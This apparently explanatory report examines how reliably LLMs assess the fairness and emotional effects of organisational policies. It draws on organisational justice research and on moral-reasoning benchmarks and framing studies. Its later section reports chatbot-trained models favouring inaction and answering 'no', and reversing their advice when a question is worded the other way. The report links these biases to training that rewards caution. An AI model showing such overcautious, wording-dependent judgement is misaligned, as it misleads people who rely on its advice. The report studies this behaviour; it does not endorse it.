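# How reliably AI systems judge the fairness and emotional effects of organisational policies

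## What it means to judge a policy's fairness and emotional effects

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A manager who has drafted a workplace policy can paste it into an LLM and ask whether it is fair and how employees will feel about it. An LLM used this way is called an AI assessor. It answers within seconds, usually in confident prose. Whether the answer deserves any weight depends partly on the LLM and partly on the question, because "fair" has several meanings and feelings about a policy are different from judgements of its fairness.

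Social scientists have studied fairness at work since the 1960s. They call it organisational justice, meaning fairness as employees perceive it. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) pooled 183 studies from a quarter of a century. Researchers' main contribution has been to divide fairness into parts.

### One policy and the three parts of organisational justice

A firm of 1,000 people announces that from next month all staff must work in the office four days a week, and that each manager may grant exceptions at their discretion. The announcement gives no reason for the change, no grounds for an exception and no way to appeal.

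Distributive justice concerns the outcome, which for a rule like this one mostly means who bears the cost. The psychologist J. S. Adams proposed in 1965 that people judge an outcome by comparing two ratios, and feel fairly treated when

own outcomes ÷ own inputs = another person's outcomes ÷ that person's inputs.

Under the attendance rule, everyone's pay stays the same. An employee with a two-hour round trip who used to come in twice a week now spends four more hours a week travelling, and pays for extra fares and perhaps childcare. A colleague who lives nearby puts in almost nothing extra, so the commuter's ratio falls while the colleague's barely moves. Equity of this sort is only one possible norm, and Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* lists equality and need as rivals that people also regard as fair in some settings. Requiring four days from everybody satisfies equality in days, though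 the burden still differs between employees. A rule based on need would start with carers and disabled staff.

There is some evidence on who might bear the burden of an order to return to the office. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 graduate employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com in 2021 and 2022. Staff with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all five days. In the five-day group 7.2% quit, against 4.8% in the hybrid group. The gap was larger among women (9.2% against 4.2%) and non-managers (8.6% against 5.3%), but managers' rates hardly differed (3.0% against 3.1%). Employees with long commutes also quit less often in the hybrid group, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The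 trial gave people home days, and taking them away may not have an equal and opposite effect. Still, the result suggests that managers, who write attendance rules, may be less affected by them than other staff.

Procedural justice concerns how the firm made the rule and how anyone can challenge it. Colquitt and colleagues give the six standard criteria, which come from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. A procedure should apply consistently across people and time, be free from bias, use accurate information, include a way to correct mistakes, meet prevailing ethical standards, and take account of the opinions of the groups it affects. The attendance rule does badly on most of these. Two parents with identical childcare problems can get opposite answers from two managers. A manager who wants a full room on Mondays has a stake in refusing. Staff cannot appeal, and as far as the announcement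 shows, nobody asked for their views beforehand, although people value being heard for its own sake.

Interactional justice concerns how the firm treats and informs people while it carries out the decision. Researchers often divide it into interpersonal justice (politeness, dignity, respect) and informational justice (honest and adequate explanation). *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) reports the best-known demonstration, a field study of a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks in two of its American plants after losing two large contracts. In the first plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting in which he showed charts of the cash-flow problem, repeatedly expressed regret and took questions for about an hour. In the second, a vice president spoke for 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason and left to catch a plane. The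 company estimated theft from the share of stock it could not account for. During the cut, this was 5.7% in the first plant and 8.9% in the second, compared with 3.7% in a third plant where pay stayed the same. Twelve of 52 workers resigned in the second plant, and one resigned in the first.

That is a striking gap for a difference in manner, but each condition had only one plant, so some unknown difference between the workforces could explain part of it. The two meetings also differed in length, content, warmth and the speaker's rank, and Greenberg could not tell which of these mattered.

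A policy can be fair in one respect and unfair in another. The firm could pay everyone's extra travel costs and shorten the day for carers, which would fix much of the distributive problem, but still let one director decide arbitrarily, with no appeal. It could consult a staff council for months and set up an appeals panel, then announce the result in a two-line email late on a Friday. Or the chief executive could explain the rule warmly and candidly while the long-distance commuters bear nearly all of the burden.

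Employees' ratings of different aspects of fairness overlap. According to Colquitt, meta-analyses put the correlation between perceived distributive and perceived procedural justice at about 0.5 to 0.6, and people tend to judge a procedure as fairer when they like its result. An AI system predicting what staff will say should therefore expect an unfavourable outcome to lower their opinion of the procedure, but when evaluating the policy itself, it should assess the outcome and the procedure separately.

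### Three questions behind "is this fair?"

A leader who pastes in the attendance announcement and types "is this fair?" may want any of three things.

Someone who asks for a judgement of a policy may want a list of concerns. That list should be complete, covering, for example, long commuters, carers, short notice, missing grounds for exceptions and the manager's conflict of interest. People also miss things, because their position shapes what they notice. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit that channels small loans to borrowers around the world, about fairness in its loan recommendations. Staff often prioritised the concerns of the group they dealt with most closely. A small study of recommendation software at one charity is weak evidence about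 personnel policy, but it is a reason to get a second list from another source. An LLM could be useful for that even if its verdicts were poor.

Judging a policy's fairness can also mean reaching a verdict, which requires a defensible moral standard. A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, and might approve the attendance rule if better collaboration outweighed the hours of travel. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in the result. Someone who might turn out to be the parent with the two-hour commute would probably want the grounds for an exception in writing. Fortin and Fellenz, in *Hypocrisies of Fairness*, favour the legal philosopher John Finnis, for whom justice aims at the flourishing of every member of a community and must attend to each person's circumstances. On that view, the manager's discretion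 has some merit, even though it did badly on the consistency criterion. These disagreements are old, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues repeat a common description of fairness as an "essentially contested concept". A fairness score of "6 out of 10" therefore means little until the assessor states and justifies the standard used.

The leader may also want a forecast of what people under the policy will feel, how strongly, for how long and in which groups. Such a forecast can be checked against what happens. The Trip.com trial offers a small example, although it concerned productivity and not emotion. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to change their productivity by −2.6% on average, while non-managers expected +0.7%. Performance reviews over the next two years showed no effect, and by the end of the six-month trial the managers' own estimate had risen to +1.0%. Because the managers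 had given a number in advance, Bloom and colleagues could compare it with the outcome.

The same trial suggests that people's feelings are hard to infer from their outward enthusiasm. Women's quit rates fell the most, yet women made up only 32% of those who volunteered for early participation, compared with 37% of those who did not. Bloom and colleagues suggest that women may have worried more about what volunteering would signal for their careers.

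Fairness and feeling influence each other. *Breaking the silence*, a paper on employees' experiences of workplace mistreatment, restates a central premise of the theory, that people's judgments of fairness affect their emotions, attitudes and conduct. But fairness and feeling have to be measured separately, so a leader who wants to know how employees feel can't rely on a fairness score. Colquitt points to hundreds of studies in which "Was that fair?" got a different answer from "Was that good?" or "Was that satisfying?". An employee can think the attendance rule is fair and still dread working under it. Colquitt also complains that the field's most visible theories treat fairness as a kind of calculation, and asks for more work on emotion.

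### Perceived fairness and fairness itself

In organisational justice research, as Colquitt and colleagues put it, an act counts as just if most people perceive it to be so. They use this definition because an ethical judgement would compare the act with a philosophical system, and often nobody agrees on the system. Perceptions, however, can be measured with a questionnaire. *One Justice or Two?* (Cugueró-Escofet and Fortin, 2014) describes the resulting division of labour, in which management scholars study subjective perceptions and philosophers treat justice as a requirement that relationships ought to meet.

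How fair a policy seems can easily differ from how fair it is, as the results from Greenberg's plants show. Workers also rated the fairness of their pay on a scale from 20 to 90. During the cut, the average was 40 in the plant with the curt announcement, 60 in the plant with the long meeting, and 61 in the plant with no pay cut. A good explanation therefore removed nearly all of the perceived unfairness, although the workers were still paid 15% less. The explanation arguably made the cut fairer, since honesty and respect are part of justice, but it is much harder to argue that it made the amount of pay fairer, which is what the workers were asked about.

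Fortin and Fellenz object that managers can raise perceived fairness without raising actual fairness. A firm can go through the motions of a fair process, or leave aggrieved employees silent because they fear for their careers or do not know whom to tell. The subtlest method is to influence what employees regard as fair, for instance by choosing which firms they compare their own with. The firm with the attendance rule might keep mentioning a competitor that demands five days, and after a year its staff survey could look excellent. Fortin and Fellenz give illustrations but no measurements, so they cannot show how often firms behave this way. Their logical point still holds, because employees may accept an unjust rule or resent a just one, such as a rule that ends a privilege a few of them enjoyed at the others' expense.

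A survey therefore cannot settle the moral question alone, but it is relevant to it. If 300 of the 1,000 employees call the exceptions arbitrary, that is a good reason to look at how managers have granted them.

Computer scientists face the same problem when they define fairness by formulas over a system's outputs. One such formula, demographic parity, requires that groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithmic system can satisfy such a formula and still seem unjust to the people it affects, partly because the formulas leave out respectful treatment, explanation and the right to contest a decision. They want a fair system both to meet the formal definition and to be judged fair by the people subject to it. Their framework is work in progress with no results of its own, and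 it concerns algorithms that make decisions, but the argument also applies to organisational policies. The firm's managers could grant exceptions to men and women at exactly the same rate, and employees who were refused without explanation would still be dissatisfied.

### How an LLM produces a judgement

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the attendance announcement and a question about it, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which developers set in training. They first adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then reward the kinds of answer that human raters or automated checks prefer. Many current models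 generate written reasoning in the same way before the answer. A verdict of "somewhat unfair" reflects patterns in what people have written about office mandates, employment law and fairness, as well as the preferences that the later training rewarded.

This process supplies no facts about the firm. The announcement does not include the number of employees with small children, the length of their commutes, what recruiters promised them about remote work, or how managers behaved the last time they had discretion. An LLM with access to the company's files may find some of this, but much of it was never written down. The model will generally produce an answer anyway, filling the gaps with what is typical of firms in general. Its judgments of interactional justice are the least reliable, because interactional justice depends more on the meeting than on the text of the rule. An assessor given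 only the terms of the pay cut Greenberg studied would have had the same input for both plants, and so no basis for predicting that resignations would be concentrated in one of them.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability means giving the same judgement when nothing relevant has changed. Validity means measuring what one claims to measure, which here is actual fairness or actual feelings. Suppose an assessor rates the attendance policy 9 out of 10 for fairness on each of fifty runs because it gives great weight to the rule binding everybody and overlooks the sentence about managers' discretion. Its ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong. A leader who repeats the question as a check will become more confident in the rating without learning whether the policy is fair.

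The opposite failure, inconsistency, is easier to spot because testing for it takes only repeated ratings and a statistic for agreement. If the ratings scatter between 3 and 9, their average might be sensible, but a leader who asks only once could get a score far from it. A single answer is useful only if the ratings are somewhat consistent.

Validity takes more work to establish because the assessor's answer must be compared with an independent reference judgement. For a list of concerns, experts can write a rubric, a list of weighted points that a good answer should contain. For a forecast of feelings, the firm can wait and measure the reactions. Moral verdicts have no comparable check, so researchers mostly rely on the opinions of ethicists or the public. Matching those opinions shows that the assessor agrees with people, who may be mistaken.

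## Tests of moral reasoning against expert and public judgement

Researchers usually test an LLM's moral reasoning on short dilemmas about one person's choice. Some compare the model's answer with an expert rubric, which mostly shows whether it raised the right concerns. Others compare its verdict with those of ordinary people. Models have done better at raising concerns than at matching public verdicts, though researchers disagree about how much better.

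### How MoReBench scores an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, averaging 195 words each, and 23,018 criteria for scoring answers to them. In 58.6% of the dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI system must make a decision itself. The criteria come from 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of whom have doctorates. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every set.

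A criterion covers a single point and has a weight between +3 (critically important) and −3 (critically detrimental). An automated judge, itself an LLM, reads the answer alongside one criterion at a time and returns yes or no. The score is then

(weight of good points made + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight,

counting all weights as positive and multiplying by 100.

A rubric for the attendance rule might have three criteria: the answer notices that long-distance commuters bear most of the burden (+3), it recommends written grounds for exceptions (+2), and it advises refusing every request from disabled staff (−3). An answer that mentioned the commuters, left out the written grounds and avoided the illegal advice would earn 3 points for the first criterion and 3 for the last, out of a possible 8, which is 75%. A blank answer would score 37.5% because it also avoids the illegal advice.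 Blank answers score lower in MoReBench, where fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from around 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They focused on the reasoning the models write before answering. On average, this reasoning met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 52.7% of those for identifying the relevant considerations, 53.6% of those for clarity and 50.1% of those for practical help. It scored lowest, at 47.9%, on logical process, which means explaining how the considerations relate to one another and making sensible trade-offs between them.

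Some of the failures would be serious in a policy review. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often discussed the considerations in a detached way and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps.

A model's score correlated only weakly with its general ability, as measured by tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference, with all correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. Chiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within five families, and the largest model did not come first in any of them. This may be because smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives the judge more to mark. After a correction for length, the largest model led in four of the five families.

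A score of 50% is not a failing grade, however, because experts with philosophical training scored only slightly higher on rubrics written by other people. To check that the rubrics did not favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had these experts write good reasoning of about 500 words for each of 30 cases, with two groups arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics seem fairly neutral between conclusions.

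### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the experts and the models had different tasks. The experts listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models wrote a single answer, which could not sensibly include all of it. They therefore gave models the experts' task. Each model wrote its own rubric for 100 of the dilemmas, and the LLM judge from MoReBench checked whether the model's rubric contained the underlying point of each human criterion.

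| Model | Score of its open-ended answer | Human points captured by its list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The open-ended scores are better than the MoReBench averages suggest, most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reasoning met only 26.9% of the logical criteria in the original test, the lowest share of any model, but for closed models such as Gemini the judge had generally seen only a summary of the reasoning. When Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models' open-ended answers to 500 dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 75.1. The answer's score is more useful because leaders usually read the answer.

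Zhu and Lazar's second complaint is about the human rubrics. The experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar found that 5,043 of 11,450 criteria (44%) broke this rule. In a dilemma about medication, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing the drug would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward, which a good answer might not mention. The rewritten criterion asks for the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options. After all the rewriting, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

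The human criteria were also harder to satisfy than model criteria that made nearly the same point. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the human criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's criterion 89.4% of the time. In one dilemma, a student wants to keep a German shepherd in a college dormitory. GPT-5.4's answer met the model's criterion, which only required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether the place was suitable. It failed the expert's criterion, which required an honest assessment of whether a small room was both suitable and humane for the dog.

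### Whether long lists explain the result

The small models' results in the table are hard to reconcile with this reply. Llama 3.2 3B, which is tiny by current standards at 3 billion parameters, still captured 81.2% of the human points. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their open-ended answers scored about 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the moral considerations that experts list. That may be true, but nearly all the models scored between 81% and 89%, so the test could also just be easy.

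There are good reasons to think that long lists of generic criteria inflated the models' scores. The prompt required at least 20 criteria, and in a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 per case, compared with the experts' 23. The judge counted a human point as matched if any item on the model's list matched it, and irrelevant items did not lower the score. A broad item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could plausibly match several specific points. Comparing each model's list with the human rubric for a different dilemma would help test this. If the list still matched, say, 50% of the points, much of the score would be due to generic items. Zhu and Lazar report no such control.

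Zhu and Lazar also report a stricter comparison, which converts each criterion into a string of numbers representing its meaning and counts two criteria as matching only if their numbers are similar enough. By this measure, 53.5% of the human concepts had a match in the models' lists. They warn that the method is crude and can fail to match two phrasings of the same concern, so 53.5% is probably too low. Still, the gap between 53.5% and 89% shows how much the result depends on what counts as the same point.

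A model can also list considerations without weighing them, even when it writes a criterion such as "weighs the commuters' lost hours against better teamwork". Zhu and Lazar argue that the improvement in scores after rewriting shows that models can weigh considerations as well as list them. But they concede that their method cannot test whether a recommendation really follows from the considerations before it.

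The rewriting can also make a criterion too easy to pass. Suppose an expert's criterion for the attendance rule was "notes that a manager who wants a full room on Mondays has a stake in refusing exceptions". A generality check might change this to "addresses possible bias in how managers grant exceptions", which almost any competent answer would pass. The expert's version is a better test of whether the assessor has understood this particular rule, and it describes a conflict of interest that the leader needs to know about.

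The scores fit this worry. On the rewritten criteria, five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored between 52 and 59 before the change and between 94 and 97 after it. Two of the five were small, and over the whole benchmark the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ended up at 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. On the criteria that passed the check and were left unchanged, the five models had already scored between 84 and 88. So models do well on points that most good answers would include, and the dispute is about the more particular ones. Some of those reflect one philosopher's pet concerns, but others are the insight that distinguishes a good review from a routine one, and nothing in an instruction to look for generality would lead an LLM to keep them.

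LLM judges add to the doubt at nearly every stage. Chiu and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-oss-120b, with human experts on 7,176 marks. On the worst of five subsets of the data, it scored 76.3 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 77.5, but cost about 80 times as much. This is decent agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion. Zhu and Lazar used the same judge to decide whether a list contains an equivalent point, and they report no comparison with human markers for that task.

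For the rewriting, GPT-5.4 decided which criteria were too narrow and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposals. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three candidate judges. When Zhu and Lazar required all three to agree, the share of human-written criteria that failed fell from the headline 44% to 23.8%. Only 5.8% of AI-written criteria failed under the same rule. The experts may have written more narrowly, or LLM judges may be more accepting of LLM phrasing, but it is hard to tell without human judges. There is no sign that the rewriting favoured the two models involved in it, since every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

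For a leader, the points missing from each side's rubrics are more informative than the totals. Zhu and Lazar examined the 100 dilemmas in which the human rubrics seemed to have most to add. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the experts'. Many of the models' extra points were advice about reasoning, such as connecting arguments to the conclusion or separating fact from assumption. The experts' rubrics had more points about effects on careers, money and reputation (152 against 85) and about institutional and social effects (198 against 135), which are common concerns in workplace policy. Respect for dignity appeared 50 times in the models' rubrics and 4 times in the experts', and humiliation or shame appeared 47 times and 4 times. These are matters of interactional justice that a busy policy team could easily forget.

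Zhu and Lazar's reply therefore refutes the claim that LLMs know only half of the relevant considerations, but it shows much less about whether models can identify which ones are decisive.

### Finding the relevant facts without help

Each dilemma in MoReBench contains only selected facts and presents them as a moral choice. A leader who pastes in a long policy hasn't selected or framed anything, so the sentence that matters may be in the middle of a paragraph about desk bookings. Policies also tend to use neutral words. The phrase "at the manager's discretion" sounds harmless, but an ethicist writing a dilemma would probably have written that the manager may refuse anyone he likes.

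*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the editing helps. It compared lay people with six LLMs, all of which now have successors: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each person and model had to name the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. About 590 other people then read the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these tasks.

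The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than them on any measure. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three models were significantly worse than the lay people at identifying the relevant features in these cases, and the other three did about as well as the lay people. Once the models had found some features, they were as good as people at attaching reasons to them and drawing a conclusion.

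The deficit is modest. Kilov and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often readers would prefer one list of features to another. Converted into probabilities, their estimates imply that a reader would prefer the lay person's list to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 59% of the time, to Gemini 1.5 Flash's 55% and to DeepSeek V3's 53%.

The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each case but took each LLM's first response. They did this in both experiments, so it cannot explain why the models' lead disappeared. Some of the models may have been trained on the published cases, which would have raised their ratings in the first experiment. The assessors were lay people, so their ratings show how good the advice seemed to them, which may differ from how good it was. They did not rate professional philosophers above other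 lay people, so either philosophers have no advantage at this task or the assessors could not see it.

The finding carries over to workplace policy only by analogy, because the cases were interpersonal and Kilov and colleagues deliberately left out legal and institutional questions. Newer models may also be much better at picking facts out of long documents. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the AI assessor's score on a tidy summary of a policy will overstate how well the assessor handles the full text. A leader who writes the summary also decides which facts matter, possibly without noticing.

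The results on missing information are more encouraging. In the first experiment, four of the six models were better than lay people at identifying what other information was needed, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better again in the second. For the attendance rule, a list of the facts missing from the announcement might be more useful than any verdict the model could give without them.

### Matching the majority and matching the spread

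*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the largest comparison of verdicts covered here. The dataset draws on a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took posts from the second half of 2024, had an LLM retell each one in neutral language, and discarded any retelling that the LLM still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 real dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgement consists of a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable and a reason for it.

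Most earlier tests had reduced such judgements to the majority verdict. Russo and colleagues kept the whole distribution. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgements, and measured

gap = | share of people who said "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that said "acceptable" |.

In a firm of 1,000 employees, 950 people might find one version of the attendance rule acceptable, and 550 might accept another. A model that answers "acceptable" every time agrees with the majority on both versions, so it would get full marks on a majority test. But the gap between its rate of "acceptable" answers and the employees' rate is 5 percentage points for the first version and 45 for the second, where it misses 450 people who object. The leader would learn nothing about the opposition from a single answer, and little more from asking again.

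Russo and colleagues compared people's moral judgements with those of ten models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The gap between the models and people was small when people largely agreed and grew as they disagreed. It averaged about 25 points for the GPT-based models, while a panel that combined all the models' answers did best, with 22. Where people split almost evenly, the gap for the GPT-based models reached about 34 points, which is larger than if they had chosen verdicts at random. In these cases they often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

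Matching the spread of public opinion tests forecasting rather than moral insight, and a model could in principle fail by being right when half the public is wrong. But a leader who wants to know how a policy will be received needs to know that spread, particularly for controversial policies, where the models did worst.

People and models differed in their reasons as well as their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used an LLM-based classifier to extract the values in each group's reasoning and sorted them into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but they were far more dominant in the models' reasoning. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up inclusivity, communication and child welfare relatively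 more often, and at least child welfare bears directly on an attendance rule.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because it sets a handful of systems against a crowd, and a single Reddit user's comments would look narrow too. The narrowness does little harm if a leader treats the AI's assessment as one opinion among several, but it does more harm if the assessment replaces a consultation, because running the same model a hundred times does not provide the range of views that a hundred employees would. Training may also encourage the narrowness. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a study of models trained with rubrics as the reward, reports that the highest-scoring moral answers were often more alike than the variety of the task would suggest.

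Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by working out which values people tend to invoke for each kind of topic, drawing small sets of values from that distribution, and telling the models to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and in the most divided cases from 31 to 5. However, they estimated the distribution from the reasons people gave in the same dataset. A firm using the method would first have to ask its employees for their reasons, and would then already know much of what it wanted the model to predict.

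Reddit users also do not represent a workforce well. They chose to comment, have no stake in the outcome, and judge one person's behaviour rather than a policy. Employees judging the attendance rule would consider how it affects their own commute.

### Lists and verdicts for workplace policies

None of these tests uses workplace policies. MoReBench comes closest because it covers business and everyday problems at work, but its dilemmas concern what a person or an AI system should do in a particular situation. A policy binds many people over time, and its fairness depends on consistency, appeals and consultation, which hardly arise in a dilemma between friends. A model could score well on all of these benchmarks and still overlook that a policy has no appeal procedure.

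The evidence is still fairly favourable for using AI to list concerns. The main weakness of Zhu and Lazar's measure is that it favours long lists, but that matters less here because the leader can cross out whatever is irrelevant. A missing concern does more harm than an unnecessary one, at least until the list is too long for anyone to read properly. The same models covered more of the experts' points when they wrote criteria than when they wrote an open-ended answer, so asking "what should a fair attendance rule take into account?" may well produce more concerns than asking "is this rule fair?", although none of these studies tested this with a real policy.

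Models' verdicts are less reliable, because they depend on a moral standard and models don't apply all standards equally well. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for 150 cases, each tied to one of five ethical theories. The models averaged 65.9% when told to reason from Kantian duties and 64.8% when told to add up gains and losses as a utilitarian would. They averaged 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for David Gauthier's theory, on which moral rules are a bargain between self-interested people. Scores also varied widely between models. On Aristotelian reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B 74.7%. A leader who wanted a review based on human flourishing, the standard that Fortin and Fellenz prefer, could get a competent one or a very poor one depending on the model.

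If a leader asks a model to judge a policy without naming an ethical standard, the model will probably mix several. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 reason about everyday moral cases in four steps, and used another LLM to identify the ethical theory behind each step. The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and 16% to 18% of the answers kept to one theory throughout. The instructions for the third step asked for multiple perspectives, which may have encouraged some of the switching.

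Mixing theories is not necessarily a fault, since thoughtful people do it too. When Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models to reason step by step within a single theory, the models' agreement with the benchmarks' own answers dropped from 60.8% to 53.4%. If the leader doesn't name a theory, the verdict on the attendance rule may be closer to ordinary opinion, but it could rest on total benefit in one paragraph and individual rights in the next, with no explanation. A verdict based on a named theory is easier for colleagues to check and dispute, even if fewer people would have reached it.

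## Experiments that change the wording but not the facts

An AI assessor can agree with most people about a policy and still be unreliable, because it might have answered differently if the leader had phrased the question another way. In a framing test, a researcher gives the model two versions of the same case that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and checks whether its judgement changes. This requires no reference judgement, so the results don't depend on whether ethicists or Reddit users were right.

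### Twenty policies and two questions

Suppose a firm puts twenty draft policies to an assessor, each in two separate conversations. One asks "should we adopt this?" and the other "should we reject this?", and the assessor must answer yes or no. The answers might come out like this:

| "Should we adopt this?" | "Should we reject this?" | Number of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 9 |
| No | Yes | 5 |
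| No | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |

For the six policies in the third row, the assessor advises against adopting them in one conversation and against rejecting them in the other, so 30% of its verdicts depend on which question it is asked. A leader who asked only the first question would adopt 9 policies (45%), and one who asked only the second would adopt 15 (75%).

One answer in each of those six pairs must be wrong, whichever moral theory is right, because changing "adopt" to "reject" alters nothing that a utilitarian or a follower of Rawls would consider relevant. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the other fourteen verdicts could be consistent but still wrong.

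This reasoning holds only if the two versions are equivalent. If the firm could also amend a policy, "no" to both questions might sensibly mean that the draft needs work, so the test has to rule that option out. LLMs also answer with some randomness. If two of the twenty verdicts change when the firm repeats the first question, the wording probably doesn't explain all six reversals. The firm also has to compare the answers pair by pair. If three policies got "no" twice and three got "yes" twice, both questions would lead it to adopt 12 policies, and the totals would match despite the six reversals.

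### The preference for inaction and for "no"

The best-known framing tests of moral advice are the four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), published in PNAS. The researchers asked LLMs both to advise people and to answer as a person would. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

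The first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. On these, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, and people have it to a lesser degree.

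The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, along with a separate bias towards answering "no". Most of the models therefore reversed their advice when the question was inverted, which people rarely did.

The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, with 491 participants, and found both biases again. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. LLMs typically answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. The average gap between the two forms of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

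404 Media also reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on. Testing only the second kind of question would have made the models look exceptionally generous.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The first had only been trained to predict text. The second had been trained further, or fine-tuned, to work as a chatbot. The third, called Centaur, had instead been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Since all three versions share the same origin, this is fairly good evidence that chatbot training produced the biases in Llama, perhaps because raters reward cautious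 answers. But the study compared only one family of models, and it cannot isolate which part of the training was responsible.

Changing how options are labelled can also change a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether LLMs tend to agree with whatever they are asked, as people often do in surveys. It found that they leaned towards answering "no" instead, even where "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement.

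These experiments concern private dilemmas, but the fault lies in how models respond to a type of question that leaders also ask about policies. It is less clear how much harm this causes. Maier told Dolan that the studies did not examine whether biased advice sways the people who receive it.

### Retests on newer models

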